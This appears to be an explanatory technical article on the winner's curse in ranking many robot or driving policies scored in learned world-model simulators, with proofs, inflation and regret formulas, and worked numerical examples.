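# The winner's curse when ranking many robot or driving policies in a learned simulator

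## How policies are scored and ranked in a learned simulator

When people score many options with some error and pick the one with the highest score, that score tends to be higher than the option's true value. This is called the winner's curse, or optimizer's curse. Developers of robots and self-driving cars routinely train many versions of a control program, test each one inside a neural network that imitates the real world, and keep the version that scores highest. On average, that version performs worse on real hardware than it did in the test, because the top score tends to reflect good luck and helpful simulator mistakes as well as real skill.

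A policy is a control program that turns observations (camera images, joint positions, a written instruction) into actions, such as a movement of a gripper or a planned path for a car. A checkpoint is a version of a policy saved during training. A learned simulator, or world model, is a trained network that stands in for reality by predicting what the policy would observe after each of its actions. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a world model if it predicts how the external world changes when the robot acts, whether the prediction is a video, a three-dimensional scene or a compressed internal state. World models used to rank policies usually generate video, because most of these policies take camera images as input.

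### From a starting scene to a score

A rollout is one attempt at a task, real or simulated. A simulated rollout begins with a real image of a starting scene, such as a banana beside a basket. The policy receives the image and the instruction and outputs an action or a short run of actions. The world model uses that output and the images so far to predict the next camera images. The policy receives these predicted images and outputs its next action, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or time runs out. After the opening image, the policy receives only generated frames, as *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) states for its own tests. A mistake in one predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can grow over a long task.

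A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the rollout succeeded. *Inertial Video World Models* scored two drawer tasks manually, counting a rollout as a success if the last frame showed the drawer open or closed, as the instruction required. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. The developer repeats this process from many starting scenes, and the policy's score is the share of rollouts judged successful.

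*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in four steps. They are part of WMBench, the paper's benchmark for testing world models as policy evaluators, so they include preparation that the user of a finished simulator would skip.

1. The researchers train policies on real-robot data and run several checkpoints on the physical robot. For every attempt they store the first observation, the instruction, video from several cameras and a human verdict on success.
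2. They train the world models on one part of the recordings. The test episodes, with their object layouts and starting states, stay out of training, so that a world model cannot do well from memory.
3. The loop runs from the first frame of a test episode: policy action, predicted images for all cameras, next action, until the task ends.
4. Automatic metrics measure image quality and motion, and a human or a vision-language model grades the outcome.

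The outcome grade rates the world model from 0 to 3, based mainly on whether the simulated attempt ended the way the real one did. If a policy drops the banana both on the robot and in the simulator, the world model can get full marks even though the policy failed. A developer using the simulator to choose among new policies has no real attempt to compare with, and relies on whether each simulated attempt succeeded or failed.

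Driving simulators follow the same cycle. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), the policy receives synchronised camera views and outputs an action or a planned trajectory. The simulator then moves the car to match, and the world model generates the next views. Each test starts with recorded driving so that the policy has time to perceive and respond before the event of interest. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) splits the simulation further, using a world model for the sensor images and separate services for traffic and physics.

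### Many candidates, few real trials

A single training run produces several candidate policies, because the training program saves checkpoints at intervals and a falling training loss does not show which of them will work best on the robot. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, ranked 12 checkpoints per run and repeated the training with 10 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), which makes 120 saved policies for one task. The number grows further when developers vary the learning rate and other hyperparameters, the amount of data, or the mixture of data sources. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, had 700 intermediate checkpoints for one pick-and-place task on one low-cost arm, from 70 runs that varied the type of policy, the number of demonstrations, their trimming and the seed.

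These choices can matter a great deal. Cutting the idle seconds from the start of each demonstration took one group of Cowling's policies from 2 successes in 40 real rollouts to 34 in 70. Four seeds of another policy type, all trained on the same 200 demonstrations, moved the arm at all in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. The usual quick test, prediction error on held-out demonstrations, differed by only about 1% among those four, so someone had to run the policies to find the good seed.

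Testing a policy on hardware is slow. Ma and colleagues cite the evaluation of OpenVLA, an open-source robot policy, in which 2,500 rollouts took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that this evaluation spanned four robot set-ups at three institutions, and that a comprehensive test of one general-purpose checkpoint can take several days. They built a robot cell that resets the scene and detects success automatically, which allows about 500 rollouts a day. Most laboratories run far fewer. Cowling's main analysis covers 930 real rollouts of 82 checkpoints, about 11 for each. For a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error over 11 rollouts is nearly 15 percentage points, which would hide most of the differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

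A learned simulator needs computing time, but nobody has to reset physical objects between trials. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states each, and says that evaluation in a world model is needed for checkpoint selection. Car makers also rank policies this way. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a ranking of six versions of a driving policy on hazardous lane changes and late deceleration.

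### What a score consists of

A score can miss the truth in two ways, and they respond differently to extra testing. It helps to write them separately:

score = true success rate + simulator error + rollout noise

In symbols, for policy *i*: S_i = T_i + M_i + ε_i.

A policy's true success rate, T, is the rate it would have over very many real attempts on the same distribution of starting scenes. Nobody observes T directly, and fifty attempts on a real robot also give only an estimate, though one without simulator error.

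Rollout noise, ε, is chance error from the draw of starting scenes and from any randomness in the policy and video generator. If a policy succeeds with probability *p* in the simulator and the developer runs *n* independent rollouts, the noise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Running four times as many rollouts halves this standard deviation.

Simulator error, M, is the gap that would remain after unlimited rollouts, and it includes errors from both the world model and the judge. The world model may show a cup as firmly held when the real gripper would have missed it, or the judge may mark a drawer as closed when it is still slightly open. Only error that differs between policies affects the ranking. If the simulator adds ten points only to policies with a sloppy grasp, it can rank the wrong policy first, whereas adding ten points to every policy would not change the order.

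The formula holds for any policy and any simulator because of how its terms are defined. Assigning sizes to the terms, or treating them as unrelated to each other, requires assumptions.

### Inflation and regret

The developer keeps the policy with the highest score. Inflation is that policy's score minus its true success rate. Regret is the true success rate of the best candidate minus that of the chosen policy. One can be large while the other is zero, as an example with three made-up policies shows.

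| | True success rate | Score in simulator 1 | Score in simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 79% | 58% |
| Policy B | 62% | 70% | 63% |
| Policy C | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Winner | | A | B |
| Inflation | | 9 points | 1 point |
| Regret | | 0 points | 8 points |

With simulator 1, the developer picks the best policy but expects it to succeed 79% of the time, when it actually succeeds 70% of the time. With simulator 2, the developer estimates B's success rate almost exactly but misses out on A, whose success rate is eight percentage points higher. Which error matters more depends on the use. Simulator 1 is good enough for a team that only wants the best available policy, but it would lead a company that requires a success rate above 75% to release a robot that falls short.

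Most of the nine points of inflation in simulator 1 come from an offset that all three policies share, and a few real trials of any one policy could reveal it. The winner's curse is the part of inflation that comes from picking the highest-scoring policy, and it appears even when a simulator is right on average.

### Measures of agreement with real trials

To check a simulator, researchers run a handful of policies both in the simulator and on the robot, then compare the success rates. Three measures are common for this comparison.

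Pearson correlation (*r*) measures how closely the points in a plot of simulated against real success rates follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman rank correlation (ρ) is the same calculation on the policies' ranks. It is 1 when the simulated and real rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes flaws in both Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation can drop when the simulator orders the policies correctly but the relation between simulated and real success rates is curved, and it varies widely when the policies have nearly equal real success rates. Swapping two nearly equal policies lowers Spearman correlation as much as swapping a good policy and a bad one. The paper instead proposes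 the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Each policy's maximum rank violation is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator orders incorrectly relative to it, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies. Lower is better, and 0 means no ordering mistakes.

Spearman correlation and MMRV can disagree about which simulator is better. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies under altered visual conditions in several conventional, physics-based simulators. SIMPLER, built by Li and colleagues, had a higher Spearman correlation with real trials than REALM did (0.70 against 0.60). But it also had a worse MMRV (0.102 against 0.046), so its ranking mistakes involved policies that were further apart in real performance. The real results in such comparisons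 are noisy too. This study ran five real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance, compared with 20 simulated ones.

For the made-up policies, simulator 2 gets *r* = 0.55, ρ = 0.5 and an MMRV of 0.053. Simulator 1 gets nearly perfect values of *r* = 0.98, ρ = 1 and an MMRV of 0, even though its winner's score is nine points too high. An offset shared by all policies does not affect any of these three measures. It does affect mean absolute error, the average gap in points between simulated and reference success rates, which *Pelican-Sim 1.0* also reports. All four measures describe the whole list of policies, whereas inflation and regret depend on the top of the list.

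### The running example

This example uses fixed numbers so that the sizes of these effects can be compared. A developer has 20 checkpoints and runs each for 50 rollouts in a learned simulator.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 20 checkpoints | chosen for the example |
| Rollouts per candidate | 50 | chosen for the example |
| Average true success rate | 60% | assumption |
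| Spread (standard deviation of true success rates across the candidates) | 5 points | assumption |
| Simulator error | mean 0, standard deviation 5 points | assumption |
| Rollout noise | standard deviation 6.9 points | √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) |

In the example, true success rates, simulator errors and rollout noise are independent and roughly normal (bell-shaped). The two 5-point figures are round-number assumptions, not measurements of any system. The number of rollouts is in a realistic range. *SC3-Eval* (2026) used 36 to 37 starting scenes for each of seven checkpoints, and *PrimeSim* used 300 per policy. On a physical robot, at OpenVLA's pace, the example's 1,000 rollouts would take 40 hours of human work.

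The example assumes that the simulator error has a mean of zero, so any average inflation must come from the selection. It also assumes that the errors are independent, which is more doubtful. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run behave much alike, so the simulator probably errs in similar ways on them, and when all candidates start from the same scenes, they share some of their chance error. Errors that all candidates share don't affect the ranking.

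With these numbers, the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5² + 6.9²) = 9.9 points, about twice that of the true success rates. The Pearson correlation between score and truth is about 5/9.9, or 0.5. Many research papers report higher correlations, and much of the difference comes from the choice of policies. If the candidates' true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 5, the same simulator with the same 50 rollouts would give a correlation of about 0.92. *PrimeSim* tested policies whose success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0% in its reference, a conventional simulator. A high correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence that a simulator can distinguish between 20 checkpoints that lie within a few points of each other.

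## Why the highest score is too high, and by how much

Suppose for now that the learned simulator and the judge make no mistakes, so rollout noise is the only source of error. Each checkpoint's score is then unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true success rate if a developer repeated the 50 rollouts many times. Yet the highest of the 20 scores is still too high on average. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this for any set of options with unbiased estimates. They were writing for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

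A policy is more likely to win when its scenes happen to favor it, so winners have, on average, been luckier than the other policies.

### The proof

Call the true success rates T_1 to T_N and the scores S_1 to S_N. Each score is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated testing equals the true rate. Let *w* be the policy with the highest score and *b* the policy with the highest true success rate. Then

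S_w − T_w ≥ S_w − T_b ≥ S_b − T_b

The first step holds because no true rate exceeds T_b, and the second because no score exceeds S_w. The scores don't affect which policy is *b*, so S_b − T_b averages zero over repeated testing. The left-hand side is the inflation, so its average cannot be below zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in this form.

The argument holds even if the errors are correlated or not bell-shaped, and even if policies have different numbers of rollouts. Average inflation is zero only if a truly best policy always gets the top score, which is rare when several candidates are close.

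The middle term, S_w − T_b, is also useful. It is the gap between the top score and the best true success rate in the whole group, and it too averages zero or more. So the top score tends to promise more than any of the candidates can deliver, including the one the developer should have picked. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how companies choose among versions of a product after an experiment, call this gap the global winner's curse. Their selective winner's curse is what is called inflation here. The two differ by exactly the regret:

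inflation = (top score − best true rate) + regret

### Three options, equal and unequal

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimates of their values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. The expected shortfall rises to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten.

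Real options are seldom equal, so Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. A mistake in the simulation made the figures they first published for this case too low, and they published new ones in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce the original page. Some of the corrected figures follow, with Δ and the disappointment both in standard deviations of the noise.

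| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters because real differences between policies reduce the bias less than the figures printed in 2006 imply. With 50 rollouts per policy, one standard deviation of noise is 6.9 points, so the row for Δ = 1.0 describes three policies with true success rates of about 53%, 60% and 67%. A developer would pick the best of them 73% of the time, and the winning score would be 3.7 points too high on average. The 2006 figures would have put the excess at 1.5 points.

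### The auction version

In its older use, "winner's curse" refers to auctions in which many bidders estimate the value of the same object and the one who overestimates it most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Winners of classroom auctions also overpaid, bidding an average of $10.01 for a jar worth $8.00. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, agrees that the auction problem and the problem of choosing the highest score have a similar mathematical structure. But bidders have rivals and can protect themselves by bidding below their own estimates, so the size of the loss depends on strategy. A developer ranking checkpoints has no opponent and scores many objects with one evaluator.

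### Equal candidates

The simplest case to calculate is a group of N policies that all have the same true success rate. The winner's inflation is then just the largest of N noise terms. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, this averages

inflation = σ × c_N

where c_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

The chance that one such variable falls below some value *x* is Φ(x), so all N fall below *x* with probability Φ(x)^N. This is also the chance that their maximum falls below *x*, and differentiating it gives the density of the maximum, N Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x), where φ is the bell curve. The constant c_N is the average of the maximum, which is the integral of *x* times this density. The integral has no simple formula for general N, but a computer can evaluate it quickly. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022)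 gives a few lines of code for this, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to N = 200.

| Candidates (N) | c_N | Upper bound √(2 ln N) | Inflation with 50 rollouts each, all policies truly at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 10.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 12.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 17.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 22.5 points |

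So if all 20 checkpoints in the running example had a true success rate of 60%, the highest-scoring one would still score about 73% on average. The developer would see a false 13-point improvement over the typical checkpoint.

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof of the bound in the third column. For any δ > 0, the exponential of δ times the largest noise term is at most the sum of the exponentials of δ times each term. For normal noise, each exponential has mean exp(δ²σ²/2), so the sum has mean N exp(δ²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of δ times the expected maximum is also at most N exp(δ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln N)/δ + δσ²/2. Setting δ = √(2 ln N)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2 ln N). The proof doesn't assume independence, so the bound also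 holds for candidates with correlated errors.

The bound is a poor estimate for the group sizes developers usually have. At 20 candidates it is 31% too high. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper on random walks, quotes a correction that subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln N) from the bound, where γ is about 0.577. This gives 3.27 for 1,000 candidates, close to the exact 3.24. For small groups it is easier to look up the constant.

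The bound does show clearly that inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 20 checkpoints to 1,000 raises inflation by a factor of 1.7. But inflation is proportional to noise, so cutting the rollouts from 50 to 12 or 13 per checkpoint doubles both. A team that spreads a fixed number of rollouts over more checkpoints therefore increases inflation in both ways.

### Candidates that differ

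Checkpoints normally do differ, and then part of a high score is skill. How much depends on the size of the real differences compared with the noise. Let τ be the spread and *m* the average true success rate. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and the top one averages

top score = m + c_N √(σ² + τ²)

If true rates and noise are both normal, a policy that scores above average owes, on average, a fixed fraction of its lead to skill:

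h = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

The rest of the lead, 1 − h, is luck. Multiplying the winner's lead by 1 − h gives the inflation:

inflation = σ² / √(σ² + τ²) × c_N

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same expression for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best version. They note that it is a form of the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the advantage of selected plants or animals will pass to their offspring.

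For the running example, σ² is 48 and τ² is 25 (in squared percentage points), so the scores have a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The top score averages 60 + 1.87 × 8.5, or about 76%. Skill accounts for 34% of that 16-point lead over the mean, which puts the winner's true success rate at about 65.5% and the inflation at 10.5 points. The best of the 20 checkpoints has a true rate of 60 + 1.87 × 5, or 69.3% on average, so the regret is 3.9 points. The top score is 6.6 points higher than the best checkpoint's true rate.

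The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the running example (no simulator error) | Top score | Winner's true success rate | Inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 65.5% | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Spread of 0 instead of 5 points | 72.9% | 60.0% | 12.9 | 0 |
| Spread of 10 points | 82.7% | 75.4% | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 100 checkpoints instead of 20 | 81.4% | 67.3% | 14.1 | 5.2 |
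| 1,000 checkpoints | 87.7% | 69.5% | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| 200 rollouts each instead of 50 | 71.4% | 67.7% | 3.7 | 1.7 |

(Each figure is rounded separately. The normal approximation becomes rough as scores approach 100%.)

Testing more candidates leads to a better policy. Between 20 and 1,000 checkpoints, the winner's true success rate rises from 65.5% to 69.5%, but the top score rises by almost 12 points. Two thirds of that rise is extra inflation, so a chart of "best score so far" against the number of checkpoints tested would overstate the improvement by a factor of about three.

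Extra rollouts reduce inflation more when the candidates differ in skill. Quadrupling the rollouts halves the noise, which would halve the inflation if the candidates were equal. Here the inflation falls by almost two thirds, because with less noise the choice of winner also depends more on skill. When the spread in skill is much larger than the noise, inflation is nearly proportional to the noise variance σ², so quadrupling the rollouts cuts it to about a quarter.

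With a fixed rollout budget, testing more checkpoints with fewer rollouts each can inflate the winner's score without finding a better policy. In the running example, a developer could use the 1,000 rollouts to test 10 of the checkpoints, chosen at random, with 100 rollouts each. The winner's true success rate would still average 65.5%, but its score would be inflated by 5.3 points instead of 10.5. Testing 40 checkpoints with 25 rollouts each would give a slightly worse winner (64.9%) with a score 18.9 points too high. The point at which testing more checkpoints stops helping depends on the spread among them, which a developer has to estimate.

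Regret equals c_N × τ × (1 − r), where *r* is the correlation between scores and true rates. Unlike inflation, it is largest at an intermediate spread. It is zero when all candidates are equally good, and small when they differ widely, because the developer then rarely chooses wrongly. Regret peaks when the spread is about 0.8 times the noise. With 50 rollouts, that spread is 5.4 points, which is very close to the spread in the running example.

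The formula also predicts that regret keeps growing as candidates are added. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) tests this with 45 policies on each of two simulated movement tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, ranked by a learned model of the physics. For each of several group sizes, they drew 200 groups of policies. As group size increased from 8 to 32, regret on a normalised scale rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on the walking task but fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 on the running task. The learned model ranked the cheetah policies almost perfectly, so there was little regret to begin with. Each task's groups overlapped because they came from the same 45 policies, so the results amount to one example of regret rising and one of it falling.

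The inflation formula itself is better supported. Hu and Tang measured the true effect of each rewritten instruction on 600 held-out questions, then imitated small evaluations by picking winners on subsets of 8 to 256 questions. Across settings, the share of the winner's lead that was real differed from the formula's prediction by an average of 0.064, where 1 means the whole lead is real. The difference fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects. The normal version overestimated the real share when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because those widened the spread of effects without making the good rewrites easier to tell apart. It would have the same problem with a group of checkpoints that includes some failed training runs.

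### Errors that candidates share

So far, each checkpoint's error has been independent of the others'. If the errors are positively correlated, the inflation shrinks. Smith and Winkler explain this with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them adds no bias.

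Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, gives the general rule for the case where every pair of candidates has the same error correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a common part, which moves all scores together, and an individual part. The common part cannot influence who wins, and choosing the maximum only exploits the individual part. Its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), so for equal candidates

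inflation = σ √(1 − ρ) × c_N

Running every checkpoint from the same starting scenes can create such a correlation, since a set with many easy scenes raises every score. If this accounted for half of the noise variance in the running example (ρ = 0.5), inflation would fall from 10.5 to 6.4 points and regret from 3.9 to 2.7, with no additional rollouts. The developer would still not know whether the set of scenes was easy. The resulting error averages to zero over many tests, but in any single test it shifts every score, including the winner's.

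How much correlation shared scenes produce depends on how alike the policies are. Ariq and Ahmad started different policies from identical states and measured the learned model's error in predicting the real result of each attempt. Across pairs of policies, the correlation between these errors averaged only 0.007 on the running task and 0.090 on the walking task. Matching the starts changed the standard deviation of the comparisons by less than 3%. Over 500 time steps, different policies soon ended up in different situations, where the model made different errors. On the walking task, the correlation fell from 0.164 for policies that visited similar states to 0.024 for those that visited different ones. Raw success scores may well be more strongly correlated than these prediction errors, because a scene with the cup out of reach is hard for every policy. Still, assuming a value like 0.5 without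 checking would be unwise. Developers can check by comparing which scenes each pair of policies failed on in their own logs.

Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run will often succeed and fail together on the same scenes, so testing five of them gives fewer than five independent chances of a lucky score. If the 20 checkpoints were four runs of five identical copies, all tested on the same scenes with the same random numbers, the relevant constant would be 1.03 (for 4 candidates) instead of 1.87 (for 20), and inflation among equally good policies would be 7.1 points instead of 12.9. This reduction disappears if each checkpoint gets its own random scenes, because even identical copies then have independent noise.

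Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, turns the idea into a formula for the effective number of candidates:

N_eff = N² / (sum of all squared correlations)

The sum runs over the N-by-N table of error correlations, including each candidate's correlation of 1 with itself. N_eff is N for independent candidates, 1 for identical ones, and 4 for the four runs of five copies. Nikolopoulos shows that for searches built from families of similar trading strategies, the best apparent result grows as √(ln N_eff).

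N_eff can be misleading when used as the number of candidates in the table of constants. For 20 candidates with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, N_eff is 3.5. Biau's formula gives the exact constant for this case, 0.71 × 1.87 = 1.32, which corresponds to between six and seven independent candidates. Using N_eff would therefore underestimate the inflation by more than a quarter. Nikolopoulos does not claim that N_eff works for every pattern of correlation. Simulating the maximum from the estimated correlations is safer and takes little extra effort.

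Biau works with the expected maximum of the correlated errors, which mathematicians call the Gaussian width, rather than a count of candidates. One of his examples resembles a hyperparameter search. Ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 versions, and each version's error is the sum of ten contributions, one per choice, whose signs depend on the choices. The expected maximum is √(2 × 10/π), or 2.52 standard deviations. That is about what 100 independent candidates would give, and well below the 3.24 for 1,000, because versions that differ in only one of the ten settings have strongly correlated errors.

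Smith and Winkler note that negative correlation between errors instead increases the expected disappointment. Strong negative correlation is hard to achieve with more than a few candidates, since 20 errors cannot all be strongly opposed to one another. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* observes that for large groups, independent errors are essentially the worst case.

### Policies with fewer tests

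The formulas above also assume that every policy's score is equally noisy. In practice, developers often stop some evaluations early and add some candidates late, so some policies are tested less than others. The least-tested policies have noisier scores, which makes them more likely to get the top score.

Suppose all 20 checkpoints truly succeed 60% of the time, but ten of them have had 200 rollouts each and the other ten only 20 each. The standard error of the measured success rate is about 3.5 points for the first ten and 11 points for the second. The top score will come from one of the checkpoints with 20 rollouts about 97% of the time.

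A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to Smith and Winkler's paper, shows how picking the highest estimate can lead to a bad choice. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. The first label reads 50 and is almost exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two random numbers of up to 20, and the highest reads 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

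When the noise is equal, the checkpoint with the top score is still a sensible choice, even though its score is too high. When the noise is unequal, the choice itself can be wrong. In the running example, suppose one checkpoint scores 78% over 20 rollouts and another scores 70% over 200. By the formula for *h*, about 17% of the first checkpoint's lead over the group average is skill, compared with 68% of the second's. Their expected true success rates are 63.1% and 66.8%, so the second checkpoint is the better choice despite its lower score. This adjustment is an example of shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian version of it as their remedy. The simplest precaution is to give every serious candidate the same number of rollouts before comparing them.

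### Searches that respond to scores

This assumes that the developer has a fixed list of candidates, tests each once and picks the best. In practice, a developer usually looks at the scores, changes something such as the data mixture, trains again and tests on the same scenes. Nikolopoulos notes that the number of candidates in such an adaptive search is often unknown, because nobody recorded the dropped variants. If a report says that the best of 5 policies scored 76%, but 60 others were tested before them, that score is probably inflated by more than a choice among 5 would suggest.

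A reported score can be too high even if nobody explicitly picks the maximum, and this commonly happens when a team stops testing once it reaches a target. A team might need a score of at least 75% and test new checkpoints until one reaches it. If every checkpoint truly succeeds 60% of the time, about one in 75 will reach the target over 50 rollouts. The team will eventually find one, and its reported score will be at least 15 points too high. Biau proves more generally that, given enough candidates, the reported result approaches the target, whatever the true success rate.

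Replacing the current best policy whenever a new one scores higher has a similar effect. Hu and Tang work out the case of a single new version that is worse than the current one by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured gain is right on average across all evaluations, but when the version appears to be an improvement and the developer keeps it, the measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. Even a single candidate can therefore produce a winner's curse if it is kept only when it scores well.

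They also measured how much the score overstates accuracy after many rounds. In their main experiments, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions per round, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final version's score on that set exceeded its accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. For first-round replacements with 16 questions, a prediction based on a separate pilot study gave an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate. In one setting, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the observed overstatement was 1.9.

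Later rounds added less inflation than the 9 points from the first round. With 16 questions, when a new version replaced an earlier winner, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted for fresh questions. This is probably because the current version's score already includes some luck, so a new version has to be even luckier, or truly better, to replace it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they did not isolate it as the cause. Lock-in would slow the growth of inflation, but it could also keep a lucky checkpoint in place over better successors for as long as the team keeps using the same scenes.

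### Choosing by one measure and reporting another

Developers don't always choose by the number they later report. They might pick the checkpoint that finishes its tasks fastest and then quote its success rate. This feels safer, since nobody has maximised the success rate. Biau shows how much safer it is. Let ρ now stand for the correlation between the measure used for choosing and the noise in the reported number. For otherwise equal candidates,

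inflation = ρ × σ × c_N

If the success rate comes from the same 50 rollouts as the completion times, the two will share some luck, because policies finish easy scenes faster and succeed in them more often. With a correlation of 0.5, the 12.9 points of inflation for 20 equal checkpoints become 6.5. With a correlation of zero, there is no inflation. Measuring the success rate on new rollouts would remove the correlation due to rollout noise. In a very large search, even a weak correlation can produce a noticeable bias, because c_N keeps growing with the number of candidates.

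Biau's main point is that if a second team repeats the whole procedure with new rollouts and gets nearly the same top score, this is not good evidence that the score is accurate. With 20 equally good checkpoints, a single checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, but the top score's standard deviation is only about 3.6. Two teams would typically report winners at around 73%, agreeing more closely than if each had tested one checkpoint chosen in advance. Both scores would be about 13 points too high, and the teams would pick the same checkpoint only one time in 20. It is therefore a warning sign when teams agree on the score but not on the winner, although this can also happen when several policies are equally good and the scores are accurate.

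### Why picking the top score is still right

Gelman points out that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will yield is too optimistic, but the decisions themselves are not bad. So the bias doesn't mean that the developer should have picked the checkpoint in second place.

Two checkpoints from the running example scored 76% and 70%. Suppose their true success rates are 68% and 64%, but nobody knows which is which. The errors are 8 and 6 points if the better policy has the higher score, and 12 and 2 points if it has the lower score. For normal noise, the likelihood depends on the sum of the squared errors, which is 100 in the first case and 148 in the second. With a noise variance of 48, the first case is 1.65 times as likely. For any two different true rates, the checkpoint with the higher score is more likely to be the better one, however inflated its score is.

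This argument assumes that the candidates are exchangeable, meaning that the developer had no reason before the test to favour one over another, and that their scores are equally noisy. Under those conditions, the expected true success rate always rises with the score, so adjusting every score for luck changes the scores but not their order. Hu and Tang's formula shows that this remains true when the candidates share part of their error. The shape of the noise also matters, because if errors are occasionally enormous, an extreme score may be better evidence of a glitch than of skill.

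Berman and colleagues found the same thing in simulated experiments comparing the plain highest average with several statistical corrections. To minimize regret, they recommended the plain version at every effect size where the choice mattered. The best method for estimating the winner's value depended on how far apart the options were. In the running example, a checkpoint picked at random would succeed 60% of the time, and the top scorer succeeds 65.5% of the time. The real gain is 5.5 percentage points, about a third of the apparent gain.

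The inflated score causes harm when someone compares it with anything outside the group. Suppose the company already has a policy on its robots, and it has succeeded 68% of the time over thousands of real attempts. The new winner's expected true success rate is 65.5%, so switching to it would lower the success rate by 2.5 points on average, even though its score of 76% makes it look like a clear improvement.

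## Simulator errors that more rollouts do not remove

Suppose one checkpoint closes its gripper slightly too early, and on 10% of starting scenes the real cup slips while the simulated cup stays in the gripper. Fifty simulated rollouts will contain about five false successes, and 5,000 will contain about 500. More rollouts make the score steadier, but it settles ten percentage points above the checkpoint's true success rate.

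The inflation formulas so far have left out this simulator error, M. Picking the highest score favors policies that the simulator overrates, as well as good policies and lucky ones.

### How much inflation remains

Let σ_M be the standard deviation of simulator error across the candidates. If skill, simulator error and rollout noise are independent and roughly normal, the two errors act like a single error with variance σ_M² + σ², and the earlier formula becomes

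inflation = (σ_M² + σ²) / √(τ² + σ_M² + σ²) × c_N

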